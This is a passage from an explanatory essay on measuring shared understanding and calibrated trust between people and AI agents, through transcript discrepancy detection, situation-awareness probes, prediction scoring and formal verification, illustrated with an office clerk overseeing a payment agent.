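Twenty pairs played four eight-minute rounds of a video game. The two players in each pair stood on the same tower and had to find and photograph certain objects. The spotter had written descriptions of the objects but couldn't see far, and the photographer had strong binoculars but depended on what the spotter said. They talked over an audio channel. People corrected the transcripts, and the model then tracked what each player believed, wanted and had agreed to do.

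The model found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair, and most were omissions. Many pairs contradicted each other less by the last round, but those that left things out tended to keep doing so. This suggests that practice helps people settle open disagreements more than it helps them notice what they haven't said.

A pair's average number of discrepancies over the first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with its number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may mean only that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. If so, the count would still help a manager decide which team to watch, but it wouldn't help her predict when a good team is about to go wrong.

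It is less clear how accurate the counts are. The paper reports that the model tracked mental states as well as human annotators did, but it doesn't report how many real discrepancies the model missed. It also compares the game scores of two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies found targets worth 5 of 19 points, and the other found targets worth 8. The researchers call this a strong correlation, but two pairs are too few to establish one.

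Their companion paper, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025), gives a better idea of the accuracy. It used six conversations between a searcher in a building and a director with an incomplete map. Three language models and two people reconstructed each speaker's beliefs from the transcript alone. A model then compared each reconstruction with one based on video. For one conversation, the researchers checked by hand whether the differences the model reported were real.

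| Who made the reconstruction | Model that judged it | Differences reported | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 88% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 73% |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 52% |

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The check also covers only the differences that a model reported. If 73 of 100 reported differences are real, the conversation may contain 80 real differences or 300. The missed ones matter most to a team that wants to know it has no serious misunderstanding, and somebody would have to go through the whole conversation independently to count them.

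The models should make some of these mistakes less often in an office. They erred mainly where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words, and typed messages about invoices contain little of either. But all these conversations were between people who had to talk to make progress, whereas a clerk and an agent may exchange only an instruction and a "Done". As in the puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1, the two may ask for few clarifications precisely when they understand each other badly, which would give a detector little evidence. The conversation also might not mention an update that removes the agent's tax tool, so the detector would have to read the agent's settings and the company's rules as well as the messages.

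### Asking members directly

The most direct check is to stop the work and ask people what is going on. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, did this during a military exercise in rescuing missing or captured personnel. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Seventeen participants, in four teams at separate locations, worked through five scenarios over three days. The researchers stopped each scenario at three random times and asked everyone the same seven questions, including how many incidents were under way, who was coordinating each one and how dangerous it was. Participants could not talk to each other during a stop.

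Saner and colleagues lowered the score of anyone who reported the wrong number of incidents. If someone reported four incidents when there were three, the researchers multiplied her score on the other questions by 0.67, because one of the incidents she reported didn't exist. They also didn't count a shared error as shared awareness, which fits the requirement that expectations be correct as well as compatible.

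Their formula for comparing two people has a weakness, however. For each question, it takes the share of incidents each person got right, p₁ and p₂, and calculates:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the clerk knows the status of only two of four disputed invoices, and a colleague knows the status of only the other two. Both score 0.5, so the similarity calculated from their scores is 1, although they disagree about all four invoices. Comparing their answers invoice by invoice would reveal the disagreement.

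People's shared awareness was better the further they were from the central coordinating team, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Questioning only the coordinators could therefore give a wrong picture of shared awareness among everyone else.

The researchers could stop the rescue because it was an exercise. A coordinator, with up to five helpers, fed new incidents into it and could say what the right answers were. Even so, the researchers asked only seven questions, partly because the right answers were hard to establish. A real operation has no such coordinator, and a surgical team or an aircrew can't stop at random moments.

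An office can stop work to ask questions, but it has to ask a fair number of them. The 3/p rule applies to answers as well as to tasks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the clerk's and the agent's expectations are wrong or incompatible, the office has to draw 59 questions at random from everything they need to know, and both have to answer every one correctly. At seven questions a stop and five minutes per stop, this takes nine stops and 45 minutes of the clerk's time, which is bearable once per version of the agent. Finding the right answers to the 59 questions probably takes longer, and the result covers only matters that somebody thought to put on the list.

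Scoring members' predictions of each other interrupts the work less, and researchers also use it to measure mental models. The agent can predict what the clerk will do without showing her the predictions. If they have been right 90% of the time and the rate falls to 80% over a week of 100 invoices, the drop is more than three times what chance typically produces. Something has changed, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it was her habits, the invoices or the agent. Walsh and Feigh found that people became more predictable as they got used to a task, so a sudden drop after several months of steady accuracy deserves more attention than one in the first week.

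The clerk, too, could make predictions. Each week, before she opens the agent's coding of ten invoices, she could note whether she expects each to be right. If her predictions are normally correct for about nine of the ten, she would get six or fewer right by chance in only about one week in 80. A score that low just after an update suggests that her picture of the agent is out of date. To check her predictions, she has to work out the correct coding for all ten invoices, but an office that already has her code a few by hand to keep in practice can use the same ones.

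### Proving statements about trust

Formal verification uses a computer to check whether a statement is true in every course of events that a mathematical model of the team allows, whereas tests only sample what the team does. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends this method to statements about trust. Its models give each member, human or machine, a set of possible actions, along with goals and intentions that the others can't see. A member's trust in another's ability or willingness to do something is a probability that the computer derives from the trusting member's beliefs. The computer can check a statement such as "A will eventually trust B, with probability at least 0.9, to complete the task".

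The running example is a game about money. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests hers with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40 and then either share it equally or keep it all. Alice is either an active investor, who invests 90% of the time, or a passive one, who invests 30% of the time. Bob wants either long-term profits or a quick gain. He shares only if he wants long-term profits and is sufficiently sure that Alice is active.

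Here is an example of a proof, using invented numbers. Suppose Bob at first thinks Alice is equally likely to be active or passive, and he needs to be 70% sure that she is active before sharing. When she invests, the probability that she is active rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so he shares if he is the long-term kind. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that he is, so her trust that he will share is 0.6. The statement "after investing, Alice trusts Bob to share with probability at least 0.5" is therefore true of this model.

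Now suppose passive people really invest half of the time. Bob's estimate reaches only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, so he keeps the money whatever his goals are. Under the corrected model, Alice's trust is 0 and the statement is false. The original proof was logically valid, but its model didn't match the real Alice and Bob.

The model of the person is an input that somebody has to get from observation or guesswork. In this example, the statement holds as long as passive people invest less than about 39% of the time. If the true rate is near 30%, a researcher would have to watch about 100 decisions by people already known to be passive to rule out 39%. Similarly, an office might prove that fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad payments get past the clerk, assuming she reads every warning. If she skips one warning in 50, the proof no longer applies, and she may well skip more in her second year than in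 her first.

Two further limits matter for teams that work together for long periods. First, Huang and colleagues show that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every such statement about every such model, because trust depends on the whole history of what has happened and histories can grow without end. They do identify restricted versions that a computer can solve. Second, the computer evaluates a statement about trust at a given moment as if members will keep their present goals and intentions from then on. It can re-evaluate trust later in the history, but only under the same assumption.

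Verification may be most useful for finding which assumptions about people matter. The office can vary the clerk's reading rate in the model from 90% to 100% to see where the guarantee fails, then measure and monitor the clerk's actual rate. The logic also covers both trust and actual probabilities, so it should be able to express calibration. For example, the office could check whether the real chance that a payment is correct is at least 0.9 whenever the clerk's trust that it is correct reaches 0.9.

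### What official guidance asks for

Standards and defence bodies ask for checks after a system enters service. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations monitor how an AI system behaves in use and plan for user feedback, incidents and changes to the system. It also recommends defining and assessing how proficient operators are with the system's performance and trustworthiness, which comes close to checking whether their trust is calibrated. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires new testing when a system changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. The same rule would suit a payment agent whose underlying model has been replaced.

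Neither document specifies how many failure-free tasks are enough, and the NIST framework explicitly leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. An office whose agent changes every six weeks therefore has to choose a number itself. If it can't reach that number through live work before the next version arrives, it has to replay old cases or persuade the supplier to change the agent less often.
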